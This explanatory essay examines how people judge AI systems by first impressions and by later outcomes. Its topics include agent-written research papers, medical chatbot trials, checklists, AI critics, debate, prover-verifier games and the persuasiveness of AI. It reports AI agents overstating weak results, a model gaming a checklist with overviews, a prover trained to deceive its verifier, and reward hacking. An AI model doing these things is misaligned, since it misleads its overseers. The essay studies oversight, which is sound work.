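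More recent evidence relies on self-reports. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates for value were lower, with AI making their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes it quick to build things that weren't worth building before, such as an interactive dashboard for a small set of results. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value. On two or more questions, seven people claimed that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could inspect the public output of two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

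### Research papers written by agents

A whole research project is harder to test than an AI agent's code, which developers can simply run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, so it couldn't look up the findings. They then asked the paper's own authors to grade the result. These judges knew the subject in depth because they had spent months on the question.

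They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further funds for experiments. They did all the engineering without human help, but the authors scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had tested their ideas on small datasets, some of them invented for the purpose, and presented weak negative results as real findings. They also stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

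Persuasive writing played no part in the agents' failure. The authors gave the two papers 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity and complained that it was hard to tell what mattered. The agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the authors later found. Over dozens of rounds of revision, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance. Their quick judgement was right in this case, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and carrying on in the same direction.

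Kirgis and colleagues avoided ordinary peer review because it is a poor measure of quality. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. A developer can exploit this inconsistency by submitting many papers and announcing only the ones accepted, much as a company can test many versions of a model on Arena.

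The authors in this study knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample, although another run on one of them, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues list other experiments in which agents did better than human experts at improving a score that a computer could calculate. This success did not carry over to deciding which experiments were worth running.

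### Chatbots that pass medical tests

A test with an answer key can also give a misleading forecast of how well a system will work in use. Chatbots do well on medical licensing exams, but *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that people who consulted chatbots did no better than people who didn't. Three doctors wrote ten short scenarios about people with symptoms and agreed on the right action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. When the researchers gave three models the full text, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right action 56.3 per cent of the time.

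The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine having the symptoms and decide what to do. They randomly assigned each person to one of the three chatbots or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, often the National Health Service's. People with a chatbot named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2 per cent of the time. The control group did about as well at choosing an action and better at naming a condition.

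The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69 per cent of the conversations, compared with 95 per cent when they were given the full text, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. People also had trouble choosing among the chatbot's suggestions. About 34 per cent of the conditions the chatbots mentioned were correct, compared with 39 per cent of those in people's final answers, so people did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant gave as a reason that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

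The researchers also checked whether tests without human users would have revealed the problem. Models' scores on licensing-exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well their users did, and in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while its users scored below 20. Simulated patients, played by GPT-4o, named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, but they did not do best on the same scenarios as real people. This mismatch is a reason to be cautious about every experiment that uses a language model in place of a person, including the virtual shop in which Liang and colleagues trained their sales assistants.

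*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests begin after someone has turned vague symptoms into a clear question, which is the hard part. Doctors do this themselves when they take a patient's history. An exam question supplies the relevant facts, so a model can answer it well without knowing what to ask a patient who mentions only a headache.

The models in the trial date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes recommended care that was not urgent enough. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), six recent models underrated the urgency of 17 to 50 per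 cent of emergencies, depending on the test format. Both studies sent the models prepared questions, so they can't show whether ordinary people now benefit more from conversations with them.

*MentalHospital* (2026) compares impressions and performance in simulated psychiatric consultations, with 12 models, 8 expert clinicians and 14 medical trainees. The best models received higher ratings than the experts for expressed empathy (2.16 against 1.22), diagnostic rigour (3.14 against 2.54) and the suitability of the treatment. But on five objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees outscored the strongest specialised medical model by an average of 27 percentage points, and the experts outscored it by 37. The experts received higher ratings for how professionally they conducted the interview, so the result depended on what the raters were judging. The objective scores come from a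 simulation and may not predict how well real patients would recover.

### Early judgements that proved right

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes a classic study in which doctors diagnosed each of 80 new patients after reading the referral letter and taking a history. For 66 patients, this diagnosis matched the one the doctors finally accepted. That is a good record for a judgement made so early, although the first diagnosis may have influenced the final one.

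These doctors, like the developers who could predict how long a task would take, had made many similar judgements before and had found out afterwards whether they were right. The reviewers of research ideas were experienced too, but reviewers usually see a paper after the experiments are over, so they may have had little practice at predicting how a proposal will turn out. If this explains the difference, a buyer would learn more from raters' records of past predictions than from their qualifications.

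Ratings can also predict popularity, as they did for Google's Nano Banana, and the developers who thought Cursor made them faster tended to keep using it. A company that sells subscriptions has good reason to care about these predictions, because continued use is what it is paid for. But people can keep using a product for the same mistaken reason they rated it highly, so retention is weak evidence that the product is effective.

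### Results that people see late or never

People can correct a mistaken opinion of a tool only if they learn how its work turned out, and often they don't. A person who follows a chatbot's advice to rest may recover for unrelated reasons and credit the chatbot. A saver who takes poor pension advice may not find out for thirty years, long after the developer has stopped collecting ratings. In both cases the person can be satisfied with the advice without having benefited from it.

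Problems with the work may also fall on someone other than the person who rates it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites figures from Faros AI, a company that tracks the work of software teams. Among 22,000 developers, individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster. The developer who writes the code benefits from the higher output, while a colleague has to review the code and another may have to fix it. These figures don't come from an experiment, so something other than AI may have caused part of the growth, and Faros has a commercial interest in problems that its product can track.

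Developers of AI systems can sometimes solve the problem by asking people for their ratings after they have seen the result, as Liang and colleagues did in their virtual shop. This works when every customer can see whether the television has the right screen. It works less well when the harm is rare, even if everyone eventually learns the result.

Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant about a headache, and ten of them need emergency treatment. One assistant tells everybody to rest. A month later, 990 people are well and pleased with the advice, so its approval is 99 per cent even if the other ten, or their families, give it the lowest possible rating. A second assistant sends those ten to hospital, along with 90 people who turn out to be fine. If the 90 resent the wasted evening and everyone else is satisfied, its approval is 91 per cent. The first assistant scores higher despite missing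 every emergency, and the developer would discover this only by looking at the ten emergencies separately.

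## Whether aided judges and checkable results can replace first impressions

Many results arrive too late to help train a system or choose between two systems, so developers have looked for ways to judge the work better before anyone uses it. They can hire better judges, ask them smaller questions, give them an AI assistant, or have a program check the answer.

### Professionals with time to read

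*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested AI models on work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on jobs they had done, and each task would take a person about seven hours. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared unlabelled work from a model and a human expert, spending over an hour on each comparison. (The blinding wasn't perfect, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.) Claude Opus 4.1 did best on the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, and graders judged its work at least as good as the human's 47.6 per cent of the time. OpenAI's own models came behind a competitor's, which is some evidence that the study was fair.

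Two graders who looked at the same work agreed 71 per cent of the time, counting a tie as half an agreement with a win or a loss. Random grading would produce about 50 per cent agreement. So any single comparison is still very noisy, even when a professional spends an hour on it.

Appearance also continued to matter. GPT-5 was one of the two models with the fewest accuracy errors, and it lost mainly because of its formatting, while Claude did especially well on layout. The researchers then gave GPT-5 a long instruction to check its work, and most of the instruction concerned fonts, slides and page images. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDF files disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The graders had good reason to care about the black squares, because a client would object to them too. But a buyer can't tell from the higher win rate whether the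 calculations improved.

A win rate also counts every loss equally. When more experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3 per cent of the losses catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5's work beat the human's 39 per cent of the time, so at most about two in every 100 tasks ended in a catastrophic failure. A developer could double or eliminate these failures without much effect on the win rate.

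Careful judging is also slow. Professionals took 109 minutes on average to review a model's work, compared with 404 minutes to do the task from scratch. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a human when nobody checked its output, but the work went only 1.12 times as fast when a professional reviewed each piece and redid the ones that fell short.

A model could do the reviewing instead. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with the professionals 66 per cent of the time, not far below their agreement with each other, but it did worse on the output of OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because models tend to rate their own writing more highly. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses the same tasks with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge, and reports that three AI judges agreed with one another 72 to 77 per cent of the time. Agreement among AI judges can't replace a comparison with professionals, because judges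 that all overrate tidy documents will still agree with one another.

Surge AI sells a ranking called Antidote as its answer to the problem. Its raters are experts who judge answers in their own fields, sometimes for hours, and every question comes from the rater's own past. The rater often knows how the matter turned out, which hired annotators and ordinary users usually don't. In one of Surge's examples, an answer about dopamine receptors linked each claim to a real page on PubMed, a database of medical research. The raters opened the links and found papers on unrelated subjects.

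The procedure is sensible, but Surge offers little evidence that it works. The company says a careful expert can tell which answer the user would still be glad to have a month later, but its announcement gives no figures for how often raters agree or how often later events prove them right. Expertise alone doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, since the researchers who reviewed Si and colleagues' proposals could not tell which ideas would succeed. Knowing the outcome can also mislead a rater. An engineer who remembers the repair that worked may mark down an answer that proposed a different one, even if it would also have worked.

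### Checklists and rubrics

An overall verdict lets a good impression on one point spill over into the others. A checklist replaces it with a series of narrow questions. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes how to train a model this way without any human ratings:

1. Several small models answer a request, with varying success, and a larger model writes a list of the ways an answer to it could fail. Each item becomes a yes-or-no question with a weight from 0 to 100.
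2. The model in training writes two answers to the request.
3. An AI judge scores both answers on each item. Where code can settle the matter, as with the number of commas, a program's verdict counts too.
4. The weighted average decides which answer is better, and training makes answers like that one more likely.

The researchers did this for 130,000 real requests, keeping the 40 per cent of pairs that differed most on at least one item. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs improved on all five of their benchmarks. Training with conventional reward models gave mixed results. One of them, Skywork, produced a much larger gain than the checklists on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares whole answers. But on IFEval, which tests exact instructions about format, it lowered the share of requests on which the model met every requirement from 72.5 to 68.0 per cent under strict marking.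 Training with checklists left that share almost unchanged, at 72.6 per cent.

Models can exploit a checklist like any other measure. In early runs, the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, because an overview could satisfy the checklist. The researchers added to every checklist an item on whether the response addressed the request directly.

Averaging creates another weakness. Suppose answers to a question about a medicine are graded on four items: the right drug (weight 100), the right dose (100), plain language (60) and brevity (40). An answer whose only fault is the wrong dose scores 200 out of 300. So does a long, technical answer with the right drug and dose. In principle, an answer has to pass every item to be acceptable, but training on the average rewards these two equally.

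The items also have to contain the knowledge that the judge lacks. "Is the calculation right?" would not have helped the saver with the fund. Hosking's annotators had a separate question about factual errors, and a confident tone still misled them. But someone who can't do the sum can mark "Does the answer say that she has lost 20 per cent?" OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, works on this principle. Doctors write the criteria for each conversation once, and a language model marks every tested model's answers against them. But a rubric can only catch mistakes that its writer foresaw, and each new question needs a new rubric.

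### AI critics

When nobody has written down what to look for, an AI system can search for faults and report them to the judge. Researchers call this scalable oversight because they hope it will let people supervise systems that know more than themselves. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a system of this kind built at OpenAI.

OpenAI's researchers had to train CriticGPT without relying on people to notice whether its criticisms were true. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs and recorded each one. They aimed for bugs that an existing critic would miss at least one time in three. Then they ranked several critiques of the altered code, already knowing what a good critique should mention. CriticGPT learned from these rankings through RLHF.

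CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's training data, had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues attribute the bugs the reviewers missed mainly to the short reviews, and then to limited knowledge of particular software libraries, which more time and pay would not have fixed.

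The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second annotator without a critique gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6 per cent of the time. The comparison favours the critic, because the 24 per cent figure covers only answers it had flagged, and because readers who have just been told of a fault may be too ready to see it. The test with inserted bugs is more convincing because the researchers knew where the bugs were.

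Critics also flag errors that don't exist. CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial objections more often than people did, and its longer lists of complaints were more likely to include both a real bug and a false one. A critic lowers *f*, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, but can also lower *t*, the share of right answers they accept. People who worked with the critic deleted many of its comments, and the resulting reviews were about as thorough as the critic's own, with fewer invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether ratings made with a critic's help train a better model, and they warn that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own.

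### Debate

A critic also makes claims that the judge must assess, so it seems natural to let the other side reply. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not, to simulate the gap between an expert and a layperson.

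In each debate, two copies of a model defended opposite answers over three rounds. In each round, they wrote their arguments at the same time, up to 150 words each, then read each other's. They could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The judge, instructed to trust only verified quotations, read the transcript and chose an answer. For comparison, other judges questioned a single "consultant", a model that defended the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

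Human judges were right 60 per cent of the time with no help, 78 per cent with a consultant and 88 per cent with a debate. People who can read the stories are right about 89 per cent of the time or more, so the debates nearly made up for not having seen the text. In debates without interaction, judges were at least 75 per cent confident on about two-thirds of the questions, and they got 94 per cent of those right.

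The experiment also made the models more persuasive to see what would happen. Khan and colleagues did this mainly by best-of-N selection, with another model choosing the argument it expected to persuade the judge best. The more persuasive the debaters, the more often the judge chose the right answer. The more persuasive the consultant, the less often the judge did. (GPT-4-Turbo was the judge in these comparisons, so the evidence for both trends comes from AI judges.)

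The consultant's effect follows from the rates *t* and *f*. If the consultant defends the right answer half the time, then:

judge's accuracy = ½ × *t* + ½ × (1 − *f*) = ½ + (*t* − *f*) / 2

Suppose half the answers are right, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of the right ones and 34 per cent of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is then 78 per cent. If a more persuasive consultant raises those rates to 96 and 60 per cent, accuracy falls to 68 per cent. A consultant who could persuade the judge to accept every answer would leave the judge right half the time, the same as guessing.

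In a debate, the judge can't accept both answers, so extra skill that helps both sides equally cancels out, and the result depends on any advantage one side has from the facts. That advantage grew with the debaters' skill, probably because skilled debaters find the quotations that settle the question, and the story contains more of these for the right answer.

The quotations matter because a chance to reply is not enough by itself. Socrates's doctor had that chance, but his jury could not check anything. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, the debater defending the wrong answer could make up a different story.

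### Debates without a hidden text

Later studies tried debate on questions closer to those people ask chatbots. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment on claims about COVID-19, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false general belief about the topic.

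| Judges | Accuracy without and with a consultant | Accuracy without and with a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, people | 60% to 78% | 60% to 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | 48% to 54% | 48% to 76% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people | 61.4% to 60.0% | 63.2% to 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, people | 51.3% to 48.8% | 41.3% to 57.6% |

Debate helped people in every row, but it helped less when there was no hidden story to quote from. The gain in the last row is statistically significant but easy to overrate. Of 92 people, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after it. Guessing would give about 46 right answers, and 53 isn't reliably better than that. Half of the improvement could have come from people abandoning a false belief and guessing. The 9-point gap between debate and consultancy at the end could also be due to chance. Carro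 and colleagues got their best result, 65.3 per cent, by combining several people's votes and giving confident people more weight. Letting people discuss the debate in a group afterwards added nothing.

These comparisons also make debate look better than it is, because they set it against a weak alternative. A consultant told to defend a falsehood half the time is worse than most advisers, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other researchers have criticised using such a consultant as the baseline for this kind of test.

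Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, addressed that objection by having a model propose its own answer and argue for it. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The questions were programming problems and logic puzzles with known solutions, and the judge could see everything. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers. The false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and judges rejected hardly any more right answers.

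In the other two combinations, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation fits the earlier results. An opponent helps if it knows something the judge doesn't and puts it in a form the judge can verify. The replies contributed almost nothing, and a single independent critique did as well as a full debate, so for problems like these, debate may take extra work without improving on a single critique.

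AI judges have given less consistent results than people. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. This is a problem for developers because people are too slow to judge the very large number of debates that training would require.

One study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), has nonetheless trained models by debate. Models trained on an AI judge's ordinary ratings became less accurate after a while, much like the over-optimised models that Gao and colleagues studied, but models that had to win debates kept their accuracy. That would be valuable for tasks without an answer key, where a developer can't tell when to stop training. However, the researchers measured accuracy with an answer key, and training directly on that key worked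 better than debate.

### Solutions written to be checked

A model can also make the judge's work easier by showing its reasoning clearly. Training on correctness alone doesn't encourage this and may discourage it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a model on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for right answers. The model got more answers right, but its solutions became harder to follow.

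Their remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier, which learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover is either "helpful", and rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, or "sneaky", and rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the game repeats. A small verifier can't follow an argument that skips steps, so the helpful prover has to spell them out.

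As training went on, people with limited time also became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions and worse at checking the sneaky prover's. The same procedure therefore trains a model to explain clearly or to deceive well, depending on whether the reward requires the answer to be right. The reward that Wen and colleagues used for arguments about passages did not require a right answer.

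The model trained for clarity solved fewer problems than a model trained only on correctness. The method also needs problems with known answers, at least for training the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues hope that later versions will need few or no such problems.

### Tests and proof checkers

For some work, a program can replace the human judge. Tests do this for code, and proof checkers such as Lean do it for mathematics. Lean verifies that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so confident prose has no effect on it. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, because a valid proof of the wrong theorem will also pass.

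Much of what people want from AI systems has no such checker. Elasky and colleagues point to creative writing and the design of scientific experiments, where models have improved more slowly than in programming.

Where tests do exist, they can accept faulty code, which rewards the model for writing it. They can also reject good code and so withhold a reward the model should have received. This does less harm in training but distorts any comparison between models.

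SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of programming ability, had the second problem. It consists of 500 real faults in open-source software. A model writes a repair, which is checked by running tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them, about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions, so at least 16 per cent of the whole set was flawed. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers the original repair can pass a faulty test that rejects other correct repairs, so part of a high score may reflect memory. OpenAI later also found faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

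People screened the problems in SWE-bench Verified before its release but missed many of these faults. The audit found them only after models had repeatedly failed the same problems. Repeated failure by good models can indicate a faulty test, but there is no similar warning when a test is too easy to pass.

METR compared test results with the judgement of software maintainers and found that code which passed the tests was often not fit to merge, meaning that a maintainer would not have added it to the project as it stood. Maintainers also have to consider whether other people will be able to understand the code and change it later. Some of their objections may be matters of taste, but they have to keep working with the code, and they can read it closely without being impressed by the explanation that came with it.

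A developer can run tests first and ask people to review only what passes. How much this helps depends on whether the two checks miss the same faults. Suppose the tests miss 20 per cent of faulty programs and reviewers miss 30 per cent. If the misses are unrelated, 6 per cent of faulty programs get past both. If reviewers miss every faulty program that the tests miss, 20 per cent get past both, as many as with the tests alone. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues was close to the second case, because the reward and the evaluators relied on the same kind of simple test.

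## What evidence should come before giving an AI system authority

An AI system has authority to the extent that people act on its output without deciding the matter for themselves. With the least authority, it gives advice that people tend to follow, as drivers follow a navigation app. With more, it makes decisions that a person must approve, such as a benefit refusal that a caseworker signs. With the most, its decisions take effect before anyone reviews them, as when a bank's software blocks a payment. Official descriptions of a system's role don't always match practice, because a caseworker who signs every refusal she receives is leaving the decisions to the system.

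### From a sales pitch to a habit

Buyers are usually the first to give an AI system authority, and many choose a system based on a demonstration or an advertisement. The American company DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called the world's first robot lawyer, which it said could draw up legal documents and help customers sue. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's and had not hired or retained any lawyers. DoNotPay settled without admitting liability. The final order, issued in February 2025, required the company to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop comparing its service to a lawyer unless it had evidence to support the comparison.

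American advertisers need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, so the FTC could rely on the lack of testing without proving that the documents were bad. But the rule covers only what a seller claims or implies. The FTC has much weaker grounds to act against a company that promises nothing and lets users form an impression from its chatbot's fluency.

Once a system is in use, people may stop checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones,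 so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done unaided. Still, these professionals often went along with a wrong suggestion even though they could see the evidence themselves.

A more accurate system can produce worse decisions if people trust it more. Suppose a system is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and its reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors, so 4 per cent of cases end in a wrong decision. Its successor is wrong in only 6 per cent of cases, but the reviewer trusts it more, checks less carefully and catches only 20 per cent of the errors. Wrong decisions rise to 4.8 per cent of cases, even though a test of the system alone would show an improvement.

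Relying on an AI system can also weaken the skills people need to review its work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, and the two groups of patients may have differed. If lost skill explains the drop, though, a hospital that withdraws the system will have doctors who are worse at finding growths than they were before it was introduced.

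In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are unable to do the job the policies give them, and that the policies make faulty systems look safe. He proposes that an agency show that its planned form of oversight works before it adopts a system. This would mean testing the caseworker and the software together, with known errors slipped in among the recommendations.

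### How a novice can choose an expert

A person who can't judge the work may still be able to judge its source. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson should decide which of two rival experts to believe. He considered five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert offers, the number of other experts who agree, appraisals of the expert by people who know the field, signs of interest or bias, and the expert's track record. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* suggests much the same questions to policymakers.

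AI systems can produce unlimited arguments, but these are weak evidence for a novice. Goldman observed that a layperson who can't follow a technical dispute may still notice who answers objections better. He also noted that quick, smooth replies might only show skill at debating.

Agreement is also easy to produce by asking several copies of one system. Suppose an adviser is right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, with both answers equally likely beforehand. Its "yes" makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour. If a second, equally good adviser agrees and its errors are unrelated to the first one's, the odds become 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 per cent. If the second adviser is a copy that would have agreed whatever the truth was, the odds remain 4 to 1. Goldman argued on similar grounds that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's opinion. Coady, in *When experts disagree*,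 replies that the principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Goldman's conclusion is well supported for identical copies. Models from rival companies are a less clear case, since they learn from much of the same text but don't always make the same mistakes.

Independent appraisal and evidence about interests have to come from outside the system. A model's account of its own reliability is another output that needs checking, and a developer's account comes from the company selling the system. A ranking company may also have a stake in how much testing its customers buy. A useful appraiser can inspect the system, knows the subject and is paid the same whatever the verdict. Some philosophers object that laypeople need expertise even to apply Goldman's tests, for instance to know which appraisers deserve trust. That is a serious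 difficulty for a saver with a pension question, but less of one for a hospital or a ministry, which can hire someone with the expertise.

Track records are the most promising of the five, because a novice can often check a prediction that she could not have made. Goldman's example is an eclipse. Few people can calculate when the next one will occur, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. An AI system can build such a record much faster than a person by working through thousands of past cases whose outcomes are known, provided those cases weren't in its training data.

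A convincing test record has to be longer than many buyers might expect. A system with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 0.999^n chance of handling *n* independent cases without an error, which falls to 5 per cent at about 3,000 cases. To rule out a higher error rate with 95 per cent confidence, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 consecutive successes. A hundred successes rule out only rates above about 3 per cent, which may be enough for a system that suggests wording for letters but far too little for one that refuses emergency payments without review. The test cases must also resemble the ones the system will meet, and a new version needs a new record, or at least a test of what changed.

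### A persuader faster than any human

Argument, the first of Goldman's sources, has become less reliable as AI systems have become better at arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. It measured shifts in opinion on the same 100-point scale as Hackenburg's earlier study, this time relative to a chat on a neutral subject.

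The AI models moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, 5.6 points further than the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. In a further study, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations, but this coaching did not significantly improve their results. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was as high as the AI average.

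The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

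Conversations with AI also changed how much people gave to charity. Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The conversations were in text, which suits the AI better than canvassers, who can usually be seen and heard.

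Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation study, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. This is reassuring about public opinion, but less so about purchases, because a manager can sign a three-year contract before the effect fades. None of these experiments had an AI argue for its own adoption, so we can only guess how well one would do. A buyer can avoid the risk by keeping the system, and the sales chatbot, out of the discussion of whether to buy it.

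### Being right and being in charge

A system that has passed every test still might not be entitled to decide. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that whoever knows best has a right to rule.

*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the argument Estlund was attacking, which holds that political questions have true answers, that a small elite knows them, and that those who know the answers should rule. Many democrats deny that the answers exist or that so few people know them. Estlund doesn't dispute the first two claims but rejects the third. Writing for Cato Unbound (2006), he considers extra votes for graduates or economists. Given the history of such schemes, reasonable citizens could doubt that the favoured group would govern better, so the arrangement can't be justified to them, even if their doubts are wrong.

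The economist Bryan Caplan answered in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us". He also thought that Estlund's standard of general acceptability came close to assuming the democracy it was meant to defend. Estlund accepts that some people can be legitimate bosses. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he denies only that superior knowledge is sufficient to make someone a legitimate boss.

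The philosopher Jason Brennan, quoted in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, also accepts that a nutritionist may not force a diet on anyone, however good the advice. He bases his case for rule by the knowledgeable on the claim that incompetence can disqualify people from holding power over others, even if competence doesn't entitle anyone to it. Estlund and Brennan disagree about voters, but their arguments are compatible when applied to a machine. A machine would have to be shown to be competent before it held power over people, and something further would have to authorise that power.

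Evidence of accuracy isn't enough to give an AI system authority, and what else is needed depends on the system's relationship to the people it affects. A patient can authorise a diagnostic program by consenting to its use. Consent means little for someone applying for a state benefit, because they have nowhere else to go. In that case, a legislature can authorise the system by a vote informed by accuracy figures, with a named official who answers for the system's decisions and an appeal to someone with power to reverse them.

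### People also get power by looking the part

One objection is that we don't demand such evidence of human beings. In *Inferences of Competence from Faces Predict Election Outcomes* (2005), Todorov, Mandisodza and colleagues showed people photographs of rival candidates for the US Congress and asked which looked more competent. The candidate they chose had won in about 70 per cent of Senate races, and people did better than chance even after seeing the faces for only one second. The researchers excluded judgements by participants who recognised a candidate. The result doesn't prove that voters decided on faces, since parties may run more presentable candidates in the races they expect to win. But it makes it hard to argue that human authority rests on proof of competence.

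Employers rely on impressions too, which is partly a reason to choose people more carefully. Sackett and colleagues (2022) re-examined decades of hiring research and estimated that scores from unstructured interviews correlate at only 0.19 with later job performance. The correlation is 0.42 for structured interviews, where interviewers ask every candidate the same job-related questions.

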